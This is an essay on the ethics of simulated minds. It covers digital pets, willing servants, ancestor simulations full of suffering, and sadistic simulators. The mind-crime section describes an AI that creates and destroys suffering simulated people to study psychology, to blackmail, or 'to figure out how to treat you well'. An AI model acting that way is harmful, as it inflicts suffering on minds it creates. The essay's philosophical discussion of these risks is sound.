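The forum post *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* suggests that companies may soon sell artificial pets, and that people will believe these pets are conscious because of how they behave, just as they do with cats. It warns that the future could be full of apparent minds that feel nothing. One reader thought it would be worse to overlook minds that are conscious, because we might cause enormous suffering in ones that don't act like humans or animals. The post's author replied that suffering is a specialized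 state that engineers are unlikely to create by accident. That is a reasonable guess about machines built from scratch, but not about a copied dog brain, which would include whatever makes dogs suffer.

### The digients

A norn dies after about nine hours of computer time. The pets in Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) live much longer. A company called Blue Gamma breeds "digients", digital animals that can learn to talk, and sells them as pets. It attracts a hundred thousand customers in the first year. But the digients become more demanding as they grow up, sales fall, and the company closes. Ana, a trainer who once worked in a zoo, adopts a digient called Jax, and her colleague Derek adopts two called Marco and Polo.

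Chiang's story is most useful for thinking through what an owner can do to a software pet that she couldn't do to a dog. It isn't evidence about whether such pets would be conscious, because Chiang writes the digients as conscious. It isn't evidence of how owners would behave either, though the abandonment in the plot is plausible, since shelters in the United States kill hundreds of thousands of unwanted dogs and cats a year.

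The owner of a simulated pet can pause it by saving its state and stopping the program. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, most of Blue Gamma's customers eventually do this to their digients, the digital pets the company sells. Ana, who has worked as a digient trainer, thinks suspension has none of the implications of euthanasia, since suspended digients are neither dead nor feeling abandoned. But when an owner restarts a digient called Tibo after a month, he insists that last month's outing was yesterday, and is sad when his friends convince him otherwise. Jax, the digient Ana is raising, then tells her that he doesn't want to miss a month.

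Ana later says she has never heard of anyone restarting a digient after more than six months. For the digient, a pause that never ends is the same as a painless death. If killing a happy dog painlessly harms it by depriving it of the rest of its life, suspending a happy digient forever harms the digient in the same way. But suspension is easier to excuse, because the owner can tell herself she will restart the digient when she has more time.

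An owner can also return a digient to an earlier saved state. When a digient called Coco becomes naughty, her owner restores a version from before the trouble began, and does it again when Coco turns out the same way. Each time, the owner erases weeks of Coco's life to get a more convenient pet. Marco and Polo later ask Derek to roll them back so they can forget a quarrel. Derek refuses, as a parent might, and tells them they will have to deal with it.

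Copying causes the worst harm in the story. A hacker copies somebody's pet, Nyyti, disables the circuit-breakers that Blue Gamma installed to block severe pain, and films the copy being beaten with a hammer. Its cartoon body can't scream, so it can only chitter. Those noises express much less than the digient feels, whereas a norn's cry of pain probably had no feeling behind it. An owner's affection protects only the copy she is looking after, so even a devoted owner of Nyyti might have been unable to help the copy that was beaten.

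Copying can also make affection a source of misery. A digient called Andro works happily as his owner's assistant, and a software company tries out copies of him. The copies keep looking for the owner and won't work for anyone else, even when the company gives its executives the owner's face and voice as a disguise. The executives have to shut the copies down.

The virtual world the digients live in closes, and its replacement can't run them. About twenty owners keep a private copy of the old world going, but it is almost empty, and the digients become bored and lonely. A dog's owner has to feed and walk it, but a digient's owner also has to maintain a world for it and find it companions. Moving the digients to the new world would cost more than the group can afford, so Ana and Derek look for a company that will pay.

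### Are loving owners enough?

The best argument for keeping simulated pets is that owners generally look after what they love. An owner who wants a cheerful companion has a reason to notice when it is miserable, while someone running a simulation to make forecasts does not. She could also do more for a simulated dog than anyone can do for a living one, by sparing it fleas, cancer and old age. If a posthuman cared about us as a good owner cares about her dog, we would be much better off than in some other simulations.

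But people often love a pet for qualities that are bad for it. Pug breeders and buyers love flat faces, so many pugs struggle to breathe. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued that making a pet combines affection with domination, and pug breeding does both. An owner who could edit a dog's brain would have far more control than a breeder. She might make the dog so devoted to her that it was miserable whenever she left the room.

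An owner's love can also fade. Chiang's digients start out with loving owners, but most end up in storage. Affection is a good reason to expect that most pets will have decent lives while their owners are interested, but a much weaker reason to expect that they will be safe afterwards, or that an owner who has stopped caring will give them to somebody else.

### Pets that want to be pets

An owner could also design a pet to want whatever life she gave it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this possibility in connection with willing servants, artificial beings with moral standing whose makers give them a desire to serve. Steve Petersen has defended making them on the grounds that such a servant gets what it most wants and would turn down freedom if offered it. Its makers also could not have given it a better life by giving it different desires, because that would arguably have produced a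 different being, so it is hard to identify a victim if all the servant's preferences are satisfied.

rgb, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that on some utilitarian views it would be right to keep happy servants captive. The usual counterexample is a group of humans whom we had genetically engineered to want to serve us. Even if they were happy, most people would feel that we had done something wrong.

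Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people who create human-grade AI should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than its creators'. They worry especially that its makers might give it a desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for their benefit. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing beings with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Schwitzgebel, in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, goes further. He argues that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put its own interests before ours, so we should not in general design persons who can be relied on never to do this. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for a posthuman to create a human pet that was guaranteed never to put its own interests before hers.

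The reply that there is no victim is weakest when serving greatly harms the servant. Suppose a servant gladly runs into a burning house to save its master's hat, and dies. It did what it most wanted, but it lost decades of happy life. Even a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure can object to designing a being that would do this. If the servant has an easy, pleasant life, the utilitarian has much less to object to, and the case against making it has to rest on autonomy or self-respect.

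Breeders have made border collies want to herd sheep, and few people think this wrongs the collies. A collie doesn't compare herding with other ways of living, as a human can, so the desire to herd hardly interferes with its control over its own life. The objections to willing servants therefore count heavily against a human pet designed to love its cage, but only slightly, if at all, against a simulated dog designed to love fetching sticks.

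In Chiang's story, the company Binary Desire offers to pay for the move to the new world in exchange for rights to copies of the digients. It would edit the copies so that they fell in love with its customers and enjoyed sex with them. Ana objects that a customer who can adjust a partner's desires never has to accommodate them. Marco sees nothing wrong with the plan. He says Blue Gamma made him like everything he likes now, so another company may make him like something else.

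Derek answers that Blue Gamma designed digients to enjoy food but didn't decide which foods, and Marco is right that this isn't much of a difference. A better answer is that Marco did not yet exist when Blue Gamma chose his desires, so he had no wishes to override. He now has wishes and friendships that editing might destroy. Marco accepts part of this. He thinks editing a digient is wrong if the digient doesn't want it, but he does want it, at least for a copy of himself.

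Ana doubts that Marco is able to consent, because he has never had a job or a romance and doesn't know what he would be agreeing to. Her objection is sensible, but Derek notices that the digients can't get that experience while they are stuck in their private world. An owner who shelters her pet could cite its inexperience forever as a reason to make its decisions. Derek signs the contract, partly to spare Ana from taking a job that would require her to wear a drug patch. Because his motives are mixed, his decision doesn't show that Marco was ready.

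A pet's apparent contentment is also poor evidence of its welfare if its owner controls how it expresses itself. Before it closed, Blue Gamma considered a breed that could understand language but not speak. An owner tired of complaints could remove a pet's ability to complain without fixing the cause, and a visitor might not be able to tell that pet from a happy one.

### What owners owe

Some writers on animal ethics think people shouldn't keep pets at all. The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that we should care for the domesticated animals that already exist but stop breeding more, because their dependence leaves them permanently at our mercy. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka disagree, arguing in *Zoopolis* (2011) that humans owe domesticated animals membership as fellow citizens because humans brought them into society and bred them to depend on it. They don't see dependence as shameful,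 since everyone is dependent for part of their life. A dog can have a say in how it lives if the people around it pay attention to its likes and dislikes.

The argument from dependence applies even more strongly to simulated pets. A stray cat can survive by catching mice, but a simulated cat stops living as soon as nobody runs it. Its maker is also more fully responsible for its needs than any breeder is. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if we brought beings like us into existence, we would probably owe them more than we ordinarily owe strangers. Their argument is about humanlike minds, but it seems to apply to any pet that can suffer.

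Paying attention to likes and dislikes works less well for simulated pets. When a dog pulls towards the park, it shows its owner a preference she didn't choose. If she wrote a simulated pet's preferences herself, following them may only mean obeying her own earlier instructions. Donaldson and Kymlicka's approach would need a further rule for simulated pets, perhaps that owners should let some of a pet's preferences develop without interference. Chiang's digients have this freedom at first, which is partly why they become so hard to look after.

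Francione's advice about breeding suggests a simpler duty, which is to start simulating a pet only if one can provide for its whole life. Ana can barely afford to do this for Jax, but a posthuman would have ample computing power. At the highest estimate above, fifteen years of a dog's life would take about 4 × 10^24 operations, which Drexler's sugar cube could perform in a little over an hour. The dog would also need company throughout its life. If its owner grew bored and simulated a conscious person to take over, the owner would have obligations to that person too.

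## Accurate histories that contain suffering

An accurate simulation of a village in 1900 would include children dying of diphtheria, even if the historian running it didn't want anyone to suffer. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before they grew up. An ancestor simulation of all 100 billion people who have ever lived would therefore include the deaths of tens of billions of children, along with every famine and massacre. If the simulated people are conscious, the historian has to ask whether an accurate history justifies making them suffer.

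### Pearce's objection

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants humanity to abolish suffering in all sentient life, thinks posthumans would never simulate their ancestors. On his website, HedWeb, he argues that "running an ancestor-simulation" sounds plausible only until we describe it as recreating Auschwitz, slavery and the burning of witches. If a man announced a terrorist attack today and called it an ancestor simulation, we would lock him up rather than fund his research. Abundant computing power makes the problem worse, because anyone who ran a million faithful histories would repeat the Holocaust a million times, committing about six trillion murders.

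An alarming description doesn't prove that an act is wrong. Having a child also means creating somebody who will fall ill and die. But a historian who simulates the past knows the horrors in advance and could leave them out, whereas parents don't know what will happen to their child and can prevent only some of it.

Pearce also argues that, unless computing power is infinite, every simulation of a harsh history takes the place of a better world. The operations that simulate 100 billion people through plague and war could give 100 billion people fifty years each without either. Someone who wanted to create lives worth living would have no reason to choose ours. This is a good argument against a simulator with that aim, but the historian wants to know what happened in 1900, and she couldn't learn that by simulating a paradise. If the argument did apply to her, she also shouldn't use the computer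 to play chess, since that too uses computing power that could run a better world.

His prediction about posthumans rests on the idea that greater intelligence includes greater empathy. He thinks a being that knew what it was like to burn alive could not set out to make it happen again. He is probably right that a mind that can't grasp other minds' experiences lacks something intellectually, but understanding pain is different from caring about it. An interrogator may understand fear and use that understanding to frighten people. A posthuman might know exactly how diphtheria feels and still think her research justifies inflicting it.

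In *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, Lyons (2013) concludes that a society which adopted Pearce's philosophy would be morally bound not to simulate our era, because an accurate simulation would have to impose war, bigotry and torture. Lyons adds that such a society could build a paradise inside a computer sooner than it would get permission to re-engineer the real world, and asks whether it would owe simulated people long or even immortal lives of bliss. Few people accept that abolishing suffering takes priority over everything else, but one can object to recreating Auschwitz without holding that view.

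### Does the value of humanity justify repeating its history?

Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that we value the existence of the human race. Pearce considers a similar reply, that most people are glad to be alive despite everything. He attributes their gladness partly to a heritable bias in favour of the way things are. That is hard to establish, and a critic could as easily accuse Pearce of a bias towards pessimism. His better argument is that we care for children with painful genetic diseases but don't set out to create more of them.

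When we call humanity's existence valuable, we are usually comparing it with there being no people at all. If those were the only choices, many of us would accept the plagues. But the historian could also simulate the twentieth century without its wars, or a village of 1900 with modern vaccines. Our reasons for preferring a flawed humanity to none don't justify choosing it over a gentler one.

The historian could answer that the gentler village would contain different people. Small changes affect which children are born, so a villager who survives diphtheria and has a good life can't complain that she would have been better off in the other village, because she would never have existed there. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. This answer works for everyone whose life is worth living, but not for a baby whose whole life is three weeks of pain, and an accurate history contains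 many such babies. Parfit also thought that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been.

We can also be glad of a result without approving of what led to it. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp may be glad that she exists, but that doesn't mean someone should have started the war. Likewise, people who are glad that humanity exists can consistently think it would be wrong to start human history again, knowing how it went.

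Bostrom's reply is even weaker if the same history is run many times. Part of what we value may be the existence of the human race, and a second run of the same century adds less of that value than the first. The thousandth run might add hardly any, but a woman burned in it suffers as much as a woman burned in the first.

So Bostrom's reply is a poor justification for running our history. But he was asking only whether moral disapproval would stop practically every civilization, and for that it's enough that decent people could disagree. Saad also doubts that prohibition would prevent such simulations. If large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, he gives only about a 5% chance that humans will refrain from running them on a large scale because of a universally enforced ban.

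### Excuses for a decent simulator

Some philosophers have looked for circumstances in which a good simulator might run a world that contains suffering. In *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, Gualeni (2021) assumes that a technologically advanced civilization is also likely to be morally advanced, and sets aside evil or deranged creators. He finds three situations in which such a civilization could be responsible for a world like ours.

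In one scenario, ours is the first simulation in which beings with moral standing have appeared. Its makers may not have expected anyone to evolve in it, and may now think that switching it off would be genocide. This could excuse somebody who set up some physical laws and waited, but not a historian who knows from the records that a war is coming. The scenario also explains very few simulations. If every civilization stops after its first painful history, then N_I in Bostrom's formula is 1, and simulated people can't outnumber real ones.

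In another, the makers expect to learn something that will do more good than the simulation does harm. Gualeni compares this to how people justify medical research on animals. The excuse gets weaker as the number of runs grows. The First World War killed roughly 20 million people. If a historian repeats it 50 times with everyone conscious, she causes a billion deaths, so what she learns would have to prevent an enormous harm. If a forecaster does 2,500 such runs and the war breaks out in half of them, 25 billion people die. The excuse could work for a handful of runs, or for models in which hardly anyone is conscious. It is much less plausible for the huge numbers that make simulated people outnumber real ones.

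Gualeni's remaining possibility is that the makers forgot about us, perhaps because somebody disabled the monitoring software by mistake. He admits that this is unlikely. It would also hardly excuse them, since a man who forgets his dog in a hot car wrongs the dog without being cruel to it.

### Mind crime

A machine might also create people who suffer even when it isn't trying to simulate anyone's history. Bostrom calls this mind crime in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The term refers to serious wrong done to minds inside a computation, often as a by-product of some other aim. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, the main example is an artificial intelligence that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. It might also create minds for blackmail, or to make people outside the simulation wonder whether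 they are simulated.

Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains how this could happen unintentionally by comparing a model of a person with a model of an aeroplane. A rough model might contain only the plane's shape, mass and engine power. A more accurate one also computes how air flows over the wings. As the predictions improve, the computation looks more like a detailed simulation of the plane in flight. A machine that keeps improving its predictions of a person might similarly end up running something that thinks and feels as the person does.

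Suppose a machine that advises doctors searches for the kindest way to tell a woman that she is dying. It tests 1,000 ways of breaking the news, each on a separate copy of her brain that it runs for ten minutes, and the doctor then uses the gentlest one with the real woman. At the highest estimate of what a brain requires, the test takes 6 × 10^22 operations, which Drexler's sugar-cube computer could perform in a minute. In that minute, 1,000 copies of the woman learn that they are dying, live through a combined week of shock and grief, and cease to exist.

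As with forecasts, this happens only if a cruder model isn't accurate enough. A machine might predict her reaction well enough from other patients' reactions, as a good nurse does. The aeroplane comparison shows that better predictions can require more detail, but it doesn't show that they require the detail that makes a mind.

Animals could suffer in this way too. A machine might rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent life arises. If it simulated animals in enough detail, it would repeat hundreds of millions of years of starvation, parasites and predators before the first human appeared.

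Mind crime is harder to prevent than the historian's project because kind people may commit it without knowing. An AI may also commit it while trying to help. One member of the reading group described an AI that treats simulated people badly "in order to figure out how to treat you well". Another member thought the outcome would still be a qualified success if the AI stopped once it matured and saw that its own values forbade this, since the later benefits would be far greater. The same member noted that this depends on how many simulations the AI ran before then and how nasty they were.

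The group also disagreed about how to classify mind crime. The book lists it among "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction and allow no second try. One reader objected that mind crime would let human beings carry on as before and could easily happen twice. The reader is right about the classification, though the failure would be no less serious for the simulated people. Another member gave a selfish reason to care about them. If they outnumber apparently real people by nine to one, anyone who says that simulated people don't matter is probably simulated too.

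### Would it be bad news to learn that our world is simulated?

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that a simulated world would be worse than an ordinary one, partly because it might be very small or end very soon. Much of what we care about would then not exist or not last. But he thinks even a large and stable simulation would be bad news, because of what its evils would reveal about its makers.

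Either the makers cannot prevent those evils or they prefer not to. If they can't, they put billions of conscious people into a world without being able to help them, which Schwitzgebel finds pathetic. He thinks it more likely that anyone able to create a world could also adjust it. Giving Hitler a heart attack would have been a minor change, and nobody would have taken it for a miracle. He concludes that the makers would be cruel or, at best, grossly irresponsible.

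Schwitzgebel considers two traditional defences of God that could also be used to defend a simulator. Leibniz held that this is the best of all possible worlds. The philosopher Eleonore Stump suggests that God may allow each person only the suffering that gives that person the best chance to flourish. Schwitzgebel doesn't claim to have refuted either, but he thinks nobody who looked at a child dying slowly of Tay-Sachs disease would come up with them unless they already believed in a good creator.

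Finally, he argues that a death through murder or neglect is worse than the same death through an unforeseeable accident. A plague in an indifferent natural world is an accident, but running one on a computer is something like murder or neglect, made worse because creators owe kindness to those they create.

In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), David Chalmers disagrees about how bad this would be. He replies that the difficulty is the familiar problem of evil, which arises for any creator. One possible answer is that the world contains enough good to outweigh the evil, so creating it was better than not creating it. He thinks such answers are about as convincing for a simulator as for a god. He suspects that if we have a creator, it is "at best morally imperfect". But we already know how much suffering there is, and he isn't sure that learning about an imperfect creator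 would make things much worse for us. We might worry more that the world could end suddenly, but also have more hope of an afterlife.

Chalmers also thinks that simulated life can be roughly as good as any other. The philosopher Grace Helton worries that the other people in a simulation might lack minds. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers replies by limiting his claim to worlds that have the same structure and corresponding minds. He agrees that it would be very bad if one's family and friends had no consciousness. But he thinks a simulated village full of conscious people should be compared with a real village, and he sees little difference between the two.

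Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the victim's life from the perpetrator's conduct. A child who dies of poison suffers the same whether a murderer put it in her food or she found it in a cupboard, but the murder is also a wrong. Schwitzgebel counts that wrong as making the world worse, while Chalmers mostly asks how good our lives are for us, so both can be right.

For a historian deciding whether to simulate the year 1900, the conduct matters most, and Schwitzgebel has the stronger argument about it. She can't take comfort in Chalmers's claim that simulated life is about as good as real life either, because if that is true, simulated diphtheria is about as bad as the real disease.

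Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't cover makers who don't know that we are conscious. A machine that modelled our world for its own purposes might regard our screams like the numbers in a weather forecast. It would then be neither cruel nor knowingly callous, though it might still be irresponsible if it could have found out that we were conscious.

### Leaving out the pain

The historian might avoid the problem if she could keep the events and remove the suffering. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent machine could simulate the past but switch off people's experience whenever their pain passed a certain threshold. Their bodies would keep screaming and struggling, but they would feel nothing. Afterwards they would have false, perhaps faint, memories of the pain.

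Switching off experience during severe pain could prevent a great deal of suffering with little loss of accuracy. Suppose an average person spends 100 hours of a fifty-year life in severe pain, or about one hour in every 4,400. If the historian switched off experience for those hours, she would spare her 100 billion people more than a billion years of severe pain in total, and they would be conscious almost all the rest of the time.

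Simulating a person's screams without the pain is difficult. If the weak form of substrate-independence is true, running the brain in full detail produces the pain along with the behaviour. To avoid this, the historian would have to replace the brain with a cruder program during the painful episode, then switch back without leaving a gap. Chalmers finds it hard to rule out beings that behave exactly as we do without being conscious, and he accepts that ethical simulators might prefer to fill their worlds with them to avoid needless suffering.

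The historian would also have to produce the false memories. Chalmers argues that if a simulation contains only New York, a New Yorker's detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco require a detailed model of San Francisco. By the same reasoning, a detailed memory of torture might require a detailed model of being tortured, and running that model could itself cause pain. But people remember pain much less vividly than they feel it, so a rough model might be enough. People who die in agony need no memories of it, so the experience of their last hours would be the easiest to leave out.

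A false memory can still cause real suffering. A soldier who wrongly remembers burning in a tank may have nightmares about it for forty years. The threshold also doesn't help with hunger, loneliness or a mother's grief, which can last for years and influence almost everything a person does. If the historian removed these too, she would have little of 1900 left to study.

Bostrom extends the idea of false memories to the possibility that there is no suffering in the world and all our memories of it are illusions. He calls this farfetched and notes that one can seriously entertain it only when one isn't suffering, since a person with toothache knows that at least one pain is real.

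Editing suffering out of a simulated history after it has happened does not undo it. If a woman burns at the stake and somebody then erases her memory, she has still burned. Gualeni considers a simulator with complete control who lets a history run, learns what she wanted, and then rewinds or changes it so that nobody had ever been oppressed. He writes that, as far as the inhabitants' experience is concerned, the bad events would not have happened. But elsewhere in the same paper he says that editing a simulation that a computer generates all at once would only create a second simulation and would not change what people experienced in the first. The same is true of rewinding, so the historian has to remove the pain before anyone feels it.

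### What happens when kind civilizations abstain

Pearce thinks kind posthumans would not run histories like ours. He takes the existence of suffering as strong evidence that our descendants will never run ancestor simulations with conscious people in them. Turchin and colleagues conclude instead that if benevolent machines refuse to run painful histories, whoever does run them is probably indifferent to suffering or worse.

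To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose there are 1,000 civilizations, of which 900 are kind, 90 are indifferent and 10 are cruel, and each can run 100 faithful histories.

| | Everyone runs them | The kind abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Histories run by kind civilizations | 90,000 | 0 |
| Histories run by indifferent civilizations | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Histories run by cruel civilizations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
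| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Cruel share | 1% | 10% |

The kind civilizations prevent 90% of the simulations, but someone who knows she lives in one of the rest has a 10% chance of having a cruel simulator, up from 1%. Her simulator is still nine times as likely to be indifferent as cruel.

Abstaining also makes it less likely that we are simulated at all, but not by enough to support Pearce's inference. Suppose each of the 1,000 civilizations has one real history with as many people as a simulated one. If everyone runs simulations, 100,000 of the 101,000 histories are simulated, or 99%. If the kind civilizations abstain, 10,000 of 11,000 are, or 91%. Turchin and colleagues suggest a fall from 99.999% to 99.9%, which would mean that about 99 of every 100 simulations had disappeared. For simulated people to become a minority in the example, the 100 remaining civilizations would have to run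 fewer than ten histories each. Pearce's inference therefore requires nearly all the unkind civilizations to hold back too, but his argument from empathy gives them no reason to.

There are 1,000 cruel histories whether or not the kind civilizations abstain, so the rise in the cruel share doesn't show that abstaining is a mistake. If the kind civilizations ran their 90,000 histories just to bring the share back down to 1%, they would add 90,000 Black Deaths without rescuing anyone. Lyons makes a similar mistake in wondering whether a society should create as many blissful minds as possible to "statistically reduce" the suffering in the universe. The new minds would make suffering a smaller proportion of all experience without reducing the amount, though there may be good reasons to create happy people anyway.

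Kind civilizations might instead run their 90,000 histories with the severe pain left out. A comfortable person could then reasonably hope to be in one of those histories, but someone in agony could rule them out, because nobody in them feels agony. She would have to reason as if the kind civilizations had run nothing, and if she is simulated, the chance that her simulator is cruel is again 10%.

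## Simulations made to torture

A historian who simulates 1900 would spare its children diphtheria if she could do so without spoiling her results, but someone who simulates a prisoner in order to torture him wants him to suffer. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, makes a similar distinction among s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. He calls suffering incidental when it is a by-product of an efficient way to reach another goal, and agential when somebody actively wants to cause harm. Factory farming produces incidental suffering, though not yet on the scale of an s-risk. Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because that makes meat cheap, and few would object to equally cheap meat from contented animals.

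Suffering that is only a by-product can therefore disappear when somebody finds a better method. Lab-grown meat could replace farmed animals, and an unconscious model that predicted just as well could replace a forecaster's simulated people. But no such invention would satisfy a simulator who wants the suffering itself.

Violent entertainment is harder to classify, because the suffering can be a by-product for one spectator and the purpose for another. Baumann lists it among the incidental causes and mentions gladiator fights and public executions. But a Roman crowd probably included some people who came for the swordplay and others who came to see a man die in pain. If they had learned afterwards that the death was faked, the second group would have felt cheated, while the first would have lost little.

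### Four motives

A simulator might torment a prisoner out of sadism or spite, because she thinks he deserves it, or to threaten somebody else. These motives differ in what would satisfy them.

| Motive | What the simulator wants | Would a prisoner who felt nothing do? |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | His suffering | No |
| Spite | The frustration of whatever he wants | Yes, if he can have aims without feelings |
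| Punishment | Suffering for the guilty | No, and he must also be the right prisoner |
| Threats | Somebody else's obedience | Yes, if that person believes he suffers |

*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for suffering, meaning a preference for suffering itself rather than for something it brings about. This is broader than the everyday meaning because a sadist need not enjoy the suffering. Someone can want a murderer to suffer without taking pleasure in it. The preference can also be conditional, for example on a belief that the victim deserves to suffer. Buhler therefore counts punishment for its own sake as a kind of sadism. Punishment is still worth treating separately, because a punisher who discovers that her prisoner is innocent has a reason to release him that a sadist indifferent to guilt lacks.

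Buhler borrows a definition of spite from *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, by Nicolas Macé and colleagues. An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Suppose a simulated novelist wants her last book to outlive her, and the simulator deletes every copy the day after she dies. She never suffers, but the simulator has frustrated her preference. Buhler thinks spite without sadism is rare among humans. Someone who makes a show of eating meat in front of a vegetarian usually wants to see the vegetarian upset, so the act is both spiteful and sadistic.

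Spite also has a use that sadism lacks, since people are less likely to bully somebody who will hit back even when doing so harms her. Buhler suggests that we might want to reduce sadism in some settings without reducing spite.

### Acts that only look sadistic

People can easily mistake other motives for sadism. Many opponents of bullfighting think that spectators enjoy the bull's pain, but Buhler points out that the spectators might simply lack empathy for the bull and enjoy watching a man do something dangerous and difficult. If so, they would be just as happy with a bull that felt nothing. A cat that plays with an injured bird probably isn't sadistic, because it would have to understand that the bird was suffering and value that. One of Buhler's readers replied that sea lions bite the fins off a fish, play catch with it, and look for another when it stops thrashing. But we would expect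 the same behavior from an animal that wanted a toy that moved.

Other acts are much harder to explain without sadism. Some people send flashing images to strangers with epilepsy, hoping to cause a seizure. A few criminals have kidnapped strangers and tortured them in secret, knowing that they would kill them soon afterwards. A torturer who hides what he does isn't trying to frighten anyone else, and he can't expect to change the behaviour of a victim who is about to die.

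The motive for public cruelty is more ambiguous. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) reports that Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. He may have wanted the suffering, but a ruler who cared only about obedience might have given the same orders.

The same ambiguity would arise in a simulation. The player who tortured norns, for instance, said he wanted to see how other players would react. A simulator who kept a dungeon might want the prisoners' pain, their submission, or the thrill of a forbidden game. Learning that the prisoners weren't conscious would ruin her fun only if she wanted their pain.

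### Experiments on cruelty

Psychologists can't let people torture each other, so they have looked for milder substitutes. The best-known experiments are in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013). Each produced usable data from 71 psychology students.

In the first experiment, students had to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing insects, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. Those who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs from the blades. Nineteen students chose to kill, 19 to help, 24 to clean toilets and nine to take the ice water.

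Some students may have chosen to kill because dropping three bugs into a machine is quicker than cleaning a toilet, so the number who did is weak evidence of sadism. The experiment examined which students chose to kill. The students had filled in the ten-item Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". A student whose score was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of choosing to kill, after adjustment for sex, fear of bugs and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, often with impulsiveness) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Without the adjustments for sex and fear of bugs, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

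Among students who scored high on sadism, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another task. Buckels and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that cruelty pleases sadists. But the students chose their own tasks, so those who killed bugs may already have differed from the others in mood or other ways.

In the second experiment, students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. Whoever won a round could blast the loser with noise of up to 90 decibels for up to five seconds. The opponent never blasted the students, so they had no provocation. 32 students could blast the opponent without doing any work, and both sadism and psychopathy predicted how hard they did it. The other 39 had to earn each blast by counting how often a letter appeared in paragraphs of nonsense text. In this group, students with higher sadism scores did the boring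 task more often (a correlation of 0.40). The link with psychopathy was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists were willing to work for the opportunity to hurt an innocent person, but their data are too weak to show that no one else was. Once they took the other traits into account, the link between sadism and working fell short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.08), and it was weaker still when they left sex out of the analysis (p = 0.14). The reported statistics also imply that this analysis used about 27 students. Moreover, counting letters in order to blast a stranger with noise is far less extreme than building a torture chamber.

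Later work supports the basic finding. In 2019, David Chester and colleagues reported eight studies, with a total of 2,255 participants, in which people with higher sadism scores were more aggressive towards both innocent targets and people who had provoked them. They felt more pleasure during the aggression, but only if they thought the target had suffered, and they tended to feel worse afterwards. Buhler's definition requires this dependence on suffering. The dependence also suggests that a sadistic simulator would care whether her victims were conscious.

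Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues found in 2021 that boredom makes such behaviour more likely. In one of their experiments, people watched either a dull film of a waterfall or a more interesting film, with a grinder and three maggots within reach. Thirteen people put a maggot through the grinder, and 12 of them were watching the waterfall. A bored posthuman might therefore torture simulated minds even if she had no particular taste for cruelty to begin with.

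### Questionnaires and their faults

The questionnaires behind these experiments are less reliable than the correlations suggest. Buhler complains that one item on the scale from the bug experiment, "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", describes a means of control rather than a wish for suffering. Many boxing fans would agree with an item on another common scale about finding fist-fights exciting. The psychologist Lucy Foulkes has similarly questioned whether researchers are measuring enjoyment of suffering or of the domination that comes with it. Dishonesty probably lowers scores, though, since people who enjoy hurting others have good reasons not to admit it.

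*What is malevolence?*, an overview of research on cruel and callous traits, cites a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. About 16.7% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would receive two. Nearly 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

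These figures don't show that one person in six is a potential torturer of strangers. A woman who agrees that she would like to make "some people" suffer may be thinking of the man who killed her son. Some respondents, perhaps 4%, may not have answered sincerely, and people endorse crueler things on a questionnaire than they would do. The item about the punch measures willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone, which is a different sense of spite from Buhler's. The item about discomfort measures callousness, and a callous simulator might let prisoners suffer without wanting them to. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes a wish for suffering regardless of the victim as rare among humans, and the survey doesn't contradict this.

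### Why would anyone evolve to want suffering?

Buhler offers several evolutionary explanations of sadism, and the most persuasive is about revenge. If people know that you will punish anyone who cheats you, they are less likely to try. But punishment takes effort, and once someone has cheated you it may not be worth it. A person who wants cheats to suffer will punish them anyway. She will also want to see them suffer, which is how she can tell that the punishment worked.

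Some evidence suggests that people want revenge for its own sake, even if the desire evolved because revenge deters offences. In economic games, people pay to punish a partner whom they know they will never meet again. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, the seriousness of the offence influences them more than whether the punishment would prevent another.

Buhler also suggests that wanting enemies to suffer helped groups intimidate and defeat them, and that wanting to hurt rivals helped individuals dominate those around them. Victor Nell traces the pleasures of cruelty back to hunting. None of this explains why somebody would torture a stranger in secret, which brings him neither safety nor status. Buhler admits that such cases are puzzling, and treats them as old desires misfiring in circumstances unlike the ones they evolved in.

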